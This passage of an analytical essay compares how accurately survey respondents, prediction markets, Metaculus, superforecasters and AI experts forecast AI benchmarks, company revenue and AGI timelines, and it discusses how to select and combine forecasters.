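|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
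| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result, so people were about as confident as they should have been. The Hypermind crowd did much worse in 2022. But little more than a third of respondents gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so five good results in one year are weaker evidence than they seem.

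The largest forecasting error on a benchmark was for Cybench, a security test. Some participants had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest that their models could help attackers. Others hadn't extrapolated the existing trend.

Forecasts of the wider effects of AI were worse. Annualized revenue grew almost fivefold during the year, while many participants had expected it to double or triple. The median participant gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% on every question, though three questions are too few to show much.

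A small expert team did better on revenue. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* predicted annualized revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI alone, and the figure reached about $20 billion, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The survey's median for three companies combined was lower than that. But the team published its scenario in April 2025, months after the survey closed, and had more recent figures to work from.

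Timing also affected the survey's ranking. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and that OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period. The announcement raised the best known FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project answered before the announcement and finished 41st of 413 overall, but 8th of the 138 people who answered early. An operator who selected the top 20 from the overall ranking would have left him out, partly because he answered before the announcement.

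Participants' views about the long-term future did not predict their accuracy. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance. This survey therefore gives operators no reason to select forecasters based on whether they expect fast or slow progress.

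Even people near the top of the ranking shared some of the crowd's errors. Ajeya Cotra finished third but was much too pessimistic about revenue, according to a review for Planned Obsolescence. Cotra made new forecasts for the year in January 2026, and by the following month those on software engineering already seemed much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

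The 2026 survey resolves at the end of the year, but other forecasts for 2026 suggest that Cotra's experience was not unusual. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert, superforecaster and member of the public all expected AI to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of December. The Anthropic model that METR added during the survey had already reached three hours and six minutes.

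### Prediction markets in 2025 and 2026

Prediction markets have resolved many AI questions since 2025, but the largest study of their calibration does not report on AI separately. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le divided Kalshi's contracts into sports, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment. On Polymarket, 42.5% of the markets were in the category "Other", which includes technology launches.

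This omission matters because calibration varied a lot by subject. Le fitted the parameters of the recalibration formula given earlier, *γ* and *τ*, to the prices in each subject. If *τ* is zero, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83% for a political contract about a week before it closes, but only 64% for a weather contract in its last hour. The study doesn't show which correction, if any, is right for a 70-cent contract on a model release. Prices also tended to be closer to 50% when the outcome was more than a month away, which would affect most markets on AI milestones.

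A single market can't show how accurate open platforms are on AI questions. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February* shows 25 linked contracts, one per company, with $22.5 million in trades. The contract on Google ended at zero, but that final price isn't evidence of accuracy, since traders could follow the public leaderboard that decided the outcome. A useful test would take the prices at a fixed time, such as a month before the deadline, in many such markets, and would have to count the 25 contracts as a single event.

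The State of AI Report, which an investor publishes every year, has graded 69 of its own predictions and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. This 48% hit rate isn't enough to judge its forecasting skill, because the predictions had no probabilities attached and the rate could be impressive or poor depending on how unlikely the events were.

### What past performance added on AI topics

The main evidence that weighting people by their records helps on AI questions comes from the Metaculus Prediction. In Grilo's data, it improved the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.160 on AI questions, a gain of 24%, compared with 4% on all questions. In Metaculus's own figures, the gain on AI questions is about half as large. The advantage seems to have been largest early on. A year before resolution, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 and the Community Prediction scored 0.254 on the same 13 AI questions.

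Seven questions from one Metaculus series, listed by Grilo, account for a third of this gain, though they make up only 11% of the 64 questions. The score on them improved from 0.203 to 0.051. Grilo's other figures imply that all seven resolved No. A mechanical rule scored 0.048 on them by starting from the share of similar questions that had resolved Yes and lowering the forecast steadily to zero. An operator could therefore have matched the Metaculus Prediction on these questions without knowing any forecaster's record. Extremising may explain part of the remaining gain.

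An earlier Metaculus contest, from late 2019 and early 2020, used a selected group of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Prieto reports that they averaged a log score of 1.77 on 11 numeric questions, compared with 0.70 in the later open tournament. The two contests asked different questions, so the selected group may have had easier ones.

The record of the earlier contest is also incomplete. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) mentions up to 40 overdue questions on what appears to be the same part of the site. The person who wrote the questions had promised to resolve them within weeks but had not done so 18 months later. Only 34 questions from the contest had resolved by 2023, so the missing ones could easily change the result.

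Metaculus has dropped the Metaculus Prediction, so we can't use it to check whether weighting would have helped on more recent AI questions. AI Digest's surveys may soon allow a more direct test. Once the 2026 questions resolve, the organisers could check whether the people who ranked highest in 2025 had a better median forecast for 2026 than all participants did, although with so few questions only a large difference would be convincing.

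## Superforecasters, AI experts and the public on AI milestones

Superforecasters have the best-documented general forecasting records, but most earned them on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has twice asked superforecasters and people who work on or study AI the same questions about AI. If a general record carries over to AI, superforecasters should do at least as well as the experts.

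### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-stage process lasting four months. Participants had more time to think than most survey respondents do, and more reason to, because the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

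By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The groups differed in accuracy on AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened on four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

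| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, the product of the ratios, about 65, would be strong evidence that the experts knew more. But all four results came from better language models, so the evidence is closer to what a single question with a ratio of about three would provide.

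However, an operator who had picked the better group would still have published a very bad forecast. As a yes/no forecast, the experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad has a Brier score of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3%.

The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Because the two groups tied over all 38 questions, an operator who selected people by their overall score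 would have learned little about who was good at forecasting AI.

Choosing between superforecasters and experts mattered far less than excluding people with little skill. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. That gap is ten times as large as the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament.

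The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. Yet individuals did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly, so the trend rule is the more useful comparison for AI questions.

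### How the expert panel works

The institute's second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed the same people about AI roughly once a month since June 2025 and is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and more than 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions.

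Most of the superforecasters earned their title in the ACE tournament, so their qualifying records are more than ten years old and do not cover language models.

For most quantities, each participant gives a central estimate and a range. The median expert, for example, expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030 and saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. Participants also explain their forecasts in writing. The institute reports the median of each group's central estimates, without weighting anyone by past accuracy.

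Experts disagree a lot. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in expert forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. A reporter or official who consults two or three experts could therefore get very different answers depending on which experts they choose.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveying the same people repeatedly, rather than once, may help to separate real changes of mind from noise and to find out who updates best. The first results are encouraging for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale up to 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap.

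In some LEAP questions, panelists forecast what the panel itself will say in a future year, and these questions are easy to misreport. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of a question on "rapid" AI progress after a critic analysed the error. The comparisons below use questions whose answers don't depend on what the panel says.

### Benchmarks

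In summer 2025, the median expert on LEAP expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a central estimate of 90% or more. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of results. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel.

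Part of the rise may have come from Epoch AI's correction of the test in June 2026. If AI systems could not score on any of the faulty problems, which made up about a third of the total, the highest possible score on the old version was about 67%, below what the experts expected for 2030. But the forecasters did not know about the errors. They were trying to predict when AI would solve such problems, and their predictions were several years too late.

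Respondents to AI Digest's survey, who followed AI closely, forecast the same benchmark much more accurately. Their median forecast was within one percentage point of the 40.7% that AI reached at the end of 2025, though the survey's high starting figure may have helped. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on its hard problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

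These scores are quite noisy. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the test set had 15 problems, and the model that scored 33% solved five of them. Each additional problem solved adds almost seven percentage points, so a model that solves eight scores 53%. Still, a model with a true success rate of 14% would be unlikely to score 53% by luck.

For software tasks, LEAP uses the time horizon defined by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert needs, that an AI completes with a given success rate. The longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. During the survey, METR added a new model with a time horizon of 3.1 hours, already above the public's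 forecast. The experts' forecast was only about 10% higher than that, with seven months of the year left. Todd had forecast six hours and wrote in October that this seemed on track.

### Company revenue

The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to Todd. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) reports $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

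Combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. At those growth rates, it would have reached between $90 billion and a little over $120 billion by the end of 2026. The superforecasters' estimate was at the low end of that range.

The companies seem to have been at least as cautious. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected at most fourfold growth. If OpenAI began the year at about $20 billion and Anthropic at about $10 billion, these figures imply a total of at most $84 billion. People with inside knowledge expected growth to slow, as it usually does in large companies, but a simple exponential curve was more accurate.

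### Famous mathematical problems

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for each. In August and September 2025, LEAP participants forecast how likely AI was to solve one or substantially assist in solving it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A quarter of the experts thought the chance by 2030 was at least 50%, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

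In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

LEAP's question will take longer to resolve because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, which cannot happen until two years after publication. The Navier–Stokes solution therefore cannot count before late 2028. The forecast of 10% by 2027 will probably get a good score, even though the solution appeared well before that deadline, and the forecast of 20% by 2030 will probably get a bad one.

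Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, 28 years too late. Todd's own forecast, a 7% chance by December 2027, was not much better.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of AI researchers, gave a reason to trust their forecasts. It acknowledged that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but argued that progress in many fields follows regular trends, which experts could use. In mathematics, most of the researchers surveyed in 2024 either did not use the trends or did not expect them to continue.

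### Which group was furthest off

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

The general finding that most people's forecasts were too slow is convincing. The ranking is less convincing, because Todd chose the questions after many of the outcomes were known and was one of the forecasters being compared. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that others were too slow supports Todd's own view. But the article also lists some of Todd's own forecasts that were too slow.

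The timing of the comparison also favors people who expect fast progress. A forecast for 2030 can turn out to be too slow as early as 2026, as happened with FrontierMath, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2030. A comparison made in 2026 will therefore find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast, even if forecasters make both errors equally often. This problem is smaller for forecasts for the end of 2025 or 2026, and most of those Todd lists were also too slow.

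LEAP's figures show only small differences between superforecasters and experts. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall. The two groups' forecasts of METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 differed by 0.1 hours. If the result is six hours, both forecasts will have been about 2.5 hours too low, and replacing one group with the other would have changed the error very little because most of it was shared bias.

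Some forecasts did err on the fast side. Its authors estimate that events overall have moved at only 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario was too low on revenue, however, putting the leading company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was already at around $65 billion. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts.

### Where superforecasters did well

Superforecasters do not always expect less from AI than experts. The table gives each group's median forecast on four LEAP questions.

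| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI completes 8-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year when AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

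ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts with that of a group of superforecasters in 2024. In July 2026 the institute that runs the benchmark announced that AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Superforecasters, AI experts and the public all seem to have expected slower AI progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were closest.

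According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many of the superforecasters chose an early date because they thought the benchmark's design made an early win more likely. ForecastBench has many questions on weather, sport and financial data, where AI systems benefit from access to data, and it tests so many systems that one may eventually win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in playing down the milestone, but considering a test's design is a legitimate part of forecasting its result.

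Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, used the same skill on the Millennium Prize question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he put the chance for 2027 at only 2% because of the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median of either group, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company might be close to a solution. If the question resolves No for 2027 and Yes for 2030, Mayland's Brier scores will be 0.0004 and 0.36, compared with 0.01 and 0.64 for the median expert's forecasts of 10% and 20%. He would do better on both dates because he separated what AI could do from when the rules would recognise it.

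Forecasts of slow change have also been more accurate about the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that none has appeared.

Forecasters underestimated how much AI would be used at work but may have overestimated how fast that use would grow. Most expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. However, LEAP had shown its participants a starting figure of 2%, which the researchers who produced it later revised to about 4.1% for November 2024. If the figures are comparable, the forecasters expected the share to double, but it grew by only about 40%.

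Self-driving taxis will provide a clearer test. They made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland expects 2.2% in 2027, which would require the share to double every year, while the experts' median of 7.3% would require it to triple every year. He expects local regulation and the need to build cars to slow adoption even if the technology improves quickly. If he is right, superforecasters will benefit here from the same caution that hurt their benchmark forecasts.

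### Why the forecasts were too slow

People who forecast geopolitics learn to expect little change, because governments usually survive the year and most threatened wars do not break out. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) notes that the political experts in Tetlock's earlier study had trouble beating simple base rates on changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators. Someone who became a superforecaster on such questions has good reason to stay close to the base rate. This habit would explain why superforecasters expected less change than experts on both AI and climate technology in 2022, but not why they were more optimistic on software tasks and drugs.

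A base rate can also come from the wrong set of cases. Many of the lower forecasts on the Millennium Prize question cited the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at a constant rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*/25).

Starting from September 2025, this rate gives a probability of 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians for the first two dates were 10% and 20%. The match may be a coincidence, since the experts mentioned many other considerations in their explanations. The rate also describes human mathematicians working without AI, so it is a weak guide to a period in which AI systems improve every few months.

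Benchmark scores cause a different kind of error, because they tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. Todd admits to having underestimated this. On such a curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a system starts at 2% and its odds of solving a problem increase fivefold each year. A forecaster who sees the first two scores and draws a straight line through them gets the following:

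| Year | Score | Straight line from the first two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 34% | 17% |
| 4 | 72% | 24% |
| 5 | 93% | 31% |

The straight line is far too low by the fourth year. But forecasters who know about the curve can still be wrong, because nobody knows in advance how steep it is or where it levels off. In AI Digest's survey, some people expected scores on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified to rise quickly because they thought the scores had reached the steep part of the curve, and the median forecast turned out too high.

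Forecasters also had to decide which trend to extend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a reasonable response to the uncertainty but underestimated progress. Todd reports correcting for this by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards.

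Lack of technical knowledge probably explains some of the superforecasters' errors in 2022, when the experts did better on all four AI outcomes. It can't be the main explanation, because the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 were just as surprised by progress in mathematics. Within LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Following how fast AI systems improve seems to help more than knowing how they work, although AI Digest's good result on FrontierMath is only one example of this.

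Low effort is another possible cause. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each LEAP survey. The second survey had five main questions, most of which required forecasts for several dates or subjects, so experts had about nine minutes per question, including the written explanation. Todd describes his own forecasts as rushed. But the superforecasters made similar forecasts to the experts despite writing longer explanations (47% were over 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'). Participants in the 2022 tournament had four months and were still badly surprised. Among the public, people with a good forecasting record in other studies expected about as much AI progress as people with a poor one, so carelessness does not seem to explain the public's slower forecasts either.

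### Choosing forecasters for AI questions

A general forecasting record helps screen out people with little skill, but it is a poor guide to who will be best on AI. Once some AI questions have resolved, an operator should give forecasters' accuracy on them more weight than a title earned on geopolitics. LEAP is building records of accuracy on AI questions, and the institute has said it wants to identify its most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics.

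If the operator based this record only on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, it would select whoever expected the fastest progress. Todd would have ranked above most of the panel on both, but expected leading AI companies to reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, a figure Todd now thinks may be too high. A better record would also include questions on adoption, employment and regulation, where someone who always expects rapid change would lose points. The operator could then score forecasts of benchmarks and wider effects separately and choose different people for each.

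Until such records exist, mixing superforecasters and experts is safer than relying on one group. In the 2022 tournament, an equal mixture would have given the four AI outcomes an average probability of 17%, compared with 10% from superforecasters alone. Averaging the two groups' median forecasts for the price of hydrogen would have given $4.00, closer to the actual $7.50 than the experts' $3.50. Mixing protects the operator from choosing the wrong group for a subject. It can't correct errors that both groups make, and the mixed forecast for the Olympiad would still have been only about 5%.

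For those errors, the operator needs a comparison that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and the simplest is a trend line shown beside the crowd's forecast. For revenue, the operator can repeat the previous year's growth rate. For a benchmark score, it can do the same with the odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers. Epoch AI measured the best FrontierMath score at about 19% at the end of 2024 and 40.7% a year later, so the odds nearly tripled. If they kept growing at this rate, the score would reach 67% by the end of 2026 and pass 75%, the experts' forecast for 2030, in spring 2027. The actual score of 94% in September 2026 was higher than this projection, but the trend was much closer than the experts' forecast.

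The operator should set the rule for the trend before asking for forecasts, and give the date and source of every figure it uses. An outdated starting figure can mislead a whole crowd, as may have happened with LEAP's 2% for AI use at work. Collecting a first forecast before showing the trend also helps keep it from pulling everyone's estimates towards the same number. Forecasters can then revise their estimates and explain why they expect progress to be faster or slower than the trend. Over time, the operator could see from this record whose reasons for departing from the trend were good, which is more useful for selection than knowing who happened to expect fast progress in a fast year.

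## Milestones too distant for a track record

Trend lines and a few years of scored AI questions can help predict next year's benchmark results, but they help much less with the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nobody has a track record on such questions, and the answer may come too late for anyone to act on it. An operator who wants to select forecasters for these questions has to use something other than past success at the same kind of task.

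### The definition can decide the answer

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, mentions a colleague who knew of at least five ways to define human-level AGI for a forecasting question. The choice of definition can shift forecasts by decades. In a survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap is reasonable because automating a job takes investment as well as a capable machine. But changing only a question's framing, with the definition held fixed, can also shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

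Metaculus defines AGI through tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass several tests, including a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must also solve the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The question on the first "general" AI system requires the system to pass a harder Turing test and use robotic hands to assemble a complicated model. That question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

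A company could have a system that does nearly all office work and never enter it in a Turing test, so these dates depend partly on whether anyone chooses to build and test a system that meets the criteria.

The LEAP panel uses an economic definition, which requires the AI to be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The question resolves Yes if more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. LEAP is due to run for three years, so someone would have to reconvene a panel to settle a question that extends to 2100.

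### What the crowds expected in 2026

The table compares Metaculus medians from mid-2026 with the medians from LEAP's spring survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June. The LEAP dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100, and both groups gave that an 80% chance.

| Forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
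| Metaculus, general AI | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| LEAP experts, if before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters, if before 2100 | not reported | 2047 | not reported |

Multiplying the LEAP figures by the 80% gives the experts a chance of AGI of about 40%, rather than 50%, by 2050 and about 60% by 2065, so their overall median is around 2057. That is about 27 years later than the Metaculus median for general AI. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the forecasters and how much from the definitions, because neither group answered the other's question.

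Readers can also check the Metaculus forecasts against one another. The site's users expect the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. That would be January 2030, ten months before their November 2030 median for the first general AI system. The two dates don't quite contradict each other, because only 357 people answered the question on superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 on general AI, and adding two medians usually gives too early a date when both distributions have a long tail of late outcomes. But the robotics requirement may well be making the general AI date later than the date the crowd would give for human-level thinking alone.

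These medians move a lot. In late October 2025, the page for Anthony's (2020) *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed a median of October 2027 for that question and June 2033 for general AI. By mid-2026, the first had moved by about six weeks and the second by more than two and a half years. The Decoder reports that the median for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that was January 2026. January 2026 passed without a resolution. The crowd has therefore sometimes expected too much progress on this question, not only too little, although a median that turns out too early isn't a failed forecast, since it leaves a 50% chance of a later date.

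### A selected group's forecast from 2023

The forecasting group Samotsvety has published some of the best-known AGI forecasts by selected forecasters. Its three founders, including Sempere and Eli Lifland, invited other forecasters with very strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open.

In September 2022, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. Lifland collected eleven forecasts, ranging from 10% to 70%, removed the lowest and highest, and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. This trimming protects the aggregate from a single extreme forecast, although that forecast may be right when the question has no track record.

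In January 2023, eight members forecast again, and this time Samotsvety (2023) did not trim. Their probabilities of AGI by 2030 were 20%, 23%, 26%, 28%, 33%, 35%, 39% and 40%. The aggregation method hardly matters when forecasts are this close together. The mean is just over 30%, the geometric mean of odds is 30%, and dropping the 20% and the 40% before taking the geometric mean would also have given 30%.

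The method did affect the median date, which ranged from 2038 to 2043 for the same eight forecasters. Samotsvety averaged the years by which each member expected a 50% chance and got 2041. The median of those eight years is 2038. In a review of AI timelines, Epoch AI fitted a curve to each member's answers and combined the curves using the geometric mean of odds, which gave a 28% chance by 2030 and a median of 2043.

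In four months, the group had also become much more optimistic about the speed of progress, moving from 32% by late 2042 to about 50% by 2041. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the definition had changed from an economic transformation to an adversarial Turing test against a very knowledgeable person. Samotsvety attributed its greater optimism to more time to think, more attention to how progress might go year by year, and experience with the latest AI systems. These are reasonable grounds for changing one's mind, but none is feedback from a resolved long-range forecast. The group notes that its record comes mostly from questions that resolved within 12 months.

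### Whether near-term accuracy carries over

If accurate short-term forecasters held distinctive views about the distant future, an operator might have some reason to adopt those views. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made both kinds of forecast. After 38 short-term questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

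Selecting the most accurate participants would therefore not have moved the group's long-range forecasts in any consistent direction. The result does not settle whether short-term skill helps with long-range forecasting. Testing that requires comparing forecasters' short-term and long-term accuracy, and nobody will know their long-term accuracy for decades. Skilled forecasters could be better at long-range questions and still disagree about AI as much as everyone else does.

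The test could also have missed a modest relationship. Suppose the true correlation between skill and a risk estimate is 0.3, but luck accounts for four fifths of the variation in accuracy scores. The expected correlation in the data is then

0.3 × √0.2 ≈ 0.13.

With 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 is not statistically significant. The participants were also mostly good forecasters with similar scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect, and the accuracy scores covered climate and weapons as well as AI. On the AI questions, the experts did better than the superforecasters. The experts also gave a higher chance (9% against 1%) that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Their better score is only weak evidence for this view, because it comes from comparing two groups on a handful of related questions. More of the tournament's questions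 resolve in 2030, which will at least allow a test over five to eight years.

Sempere argues that a short record might even favour worse forecasters. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of occurring each year, it takes 50 years on average to occur, and until then a person who says 0% has a better record than one who says 2%. The chance of 20 years without the catastrophe is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so an operator who selects by a 20-year record would prefer the worse forecaster about two times out of three.

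There is little direct evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Sempere cites a study by Tetlock in which experts' 25-year forecasts of slow-moving political variables had a Brier score of 0.07. This good score may not reflect skill, because if the events happened 7.5% of the time, someone who forecast 7.5% every time would score the same.

### Short-term indicators

One workaround is to forecast events that will resolve soon and whose outcomes should differ depending on whether AGI is near. For this purpose, forecasters can use LEAP's questions about the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

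Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and thinks AI will complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028 in 90% of the worlds where AGI arrives by 2035 and in 50% of the others. If AI reaches that level, the chance of AGI by 2035 rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 44%,

and if it does not, the chance falls to 8%. The indicator looks very informative. But if the second figure is 80% instead of 50%, success raises the chance only to 33%. The operator can score the forecast of the indicator, but it can't score the 90% or the 50%, and two people who agree about everything measurable may disagree about those.

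Indicators also miss changes that take an unexpected form. Sempere points out that portable music players offered people a different experience rather than automating concert halls, so a question about what share of existing work machines have taken over could understate the effect of AI. One remedy is to combine several overlapping questions into an index, as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has proposed. An index depends less on the wording of any single question, but it takes more work to write, and forecasters may find near-identical questions dull.

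In another kind of chain, forecasters predict what a group will predict a year from now. An operator could ask them in January what the Metaculus median for AGI will be the following January, and score the answers after only 12 months. This rewards people who understand how opinion will move. That skill is related to forecasting AGI because opinion responds to news, but in a quiet year the best strategy is to repeat the current median.

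### Conditional questions

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different policies or levels of investment, because an official can learn little about what to do from a date alone. Platforms score forecasts on a conditional question only if its condition comes true, so many of these forecasts are never scored.

The larger difficulty, which Alexander illustrates with elections and the economy, is that a conditional forecast does not measure cause and effect. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the government is more likely to pass a licensing law if progress is fast. These invented figures show the chance of AGI by 2035:

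| Progress | Chance that the law passes | AGI by 2035 with the law | AGI by 2035 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Slow | 20% | 5% | 10% |
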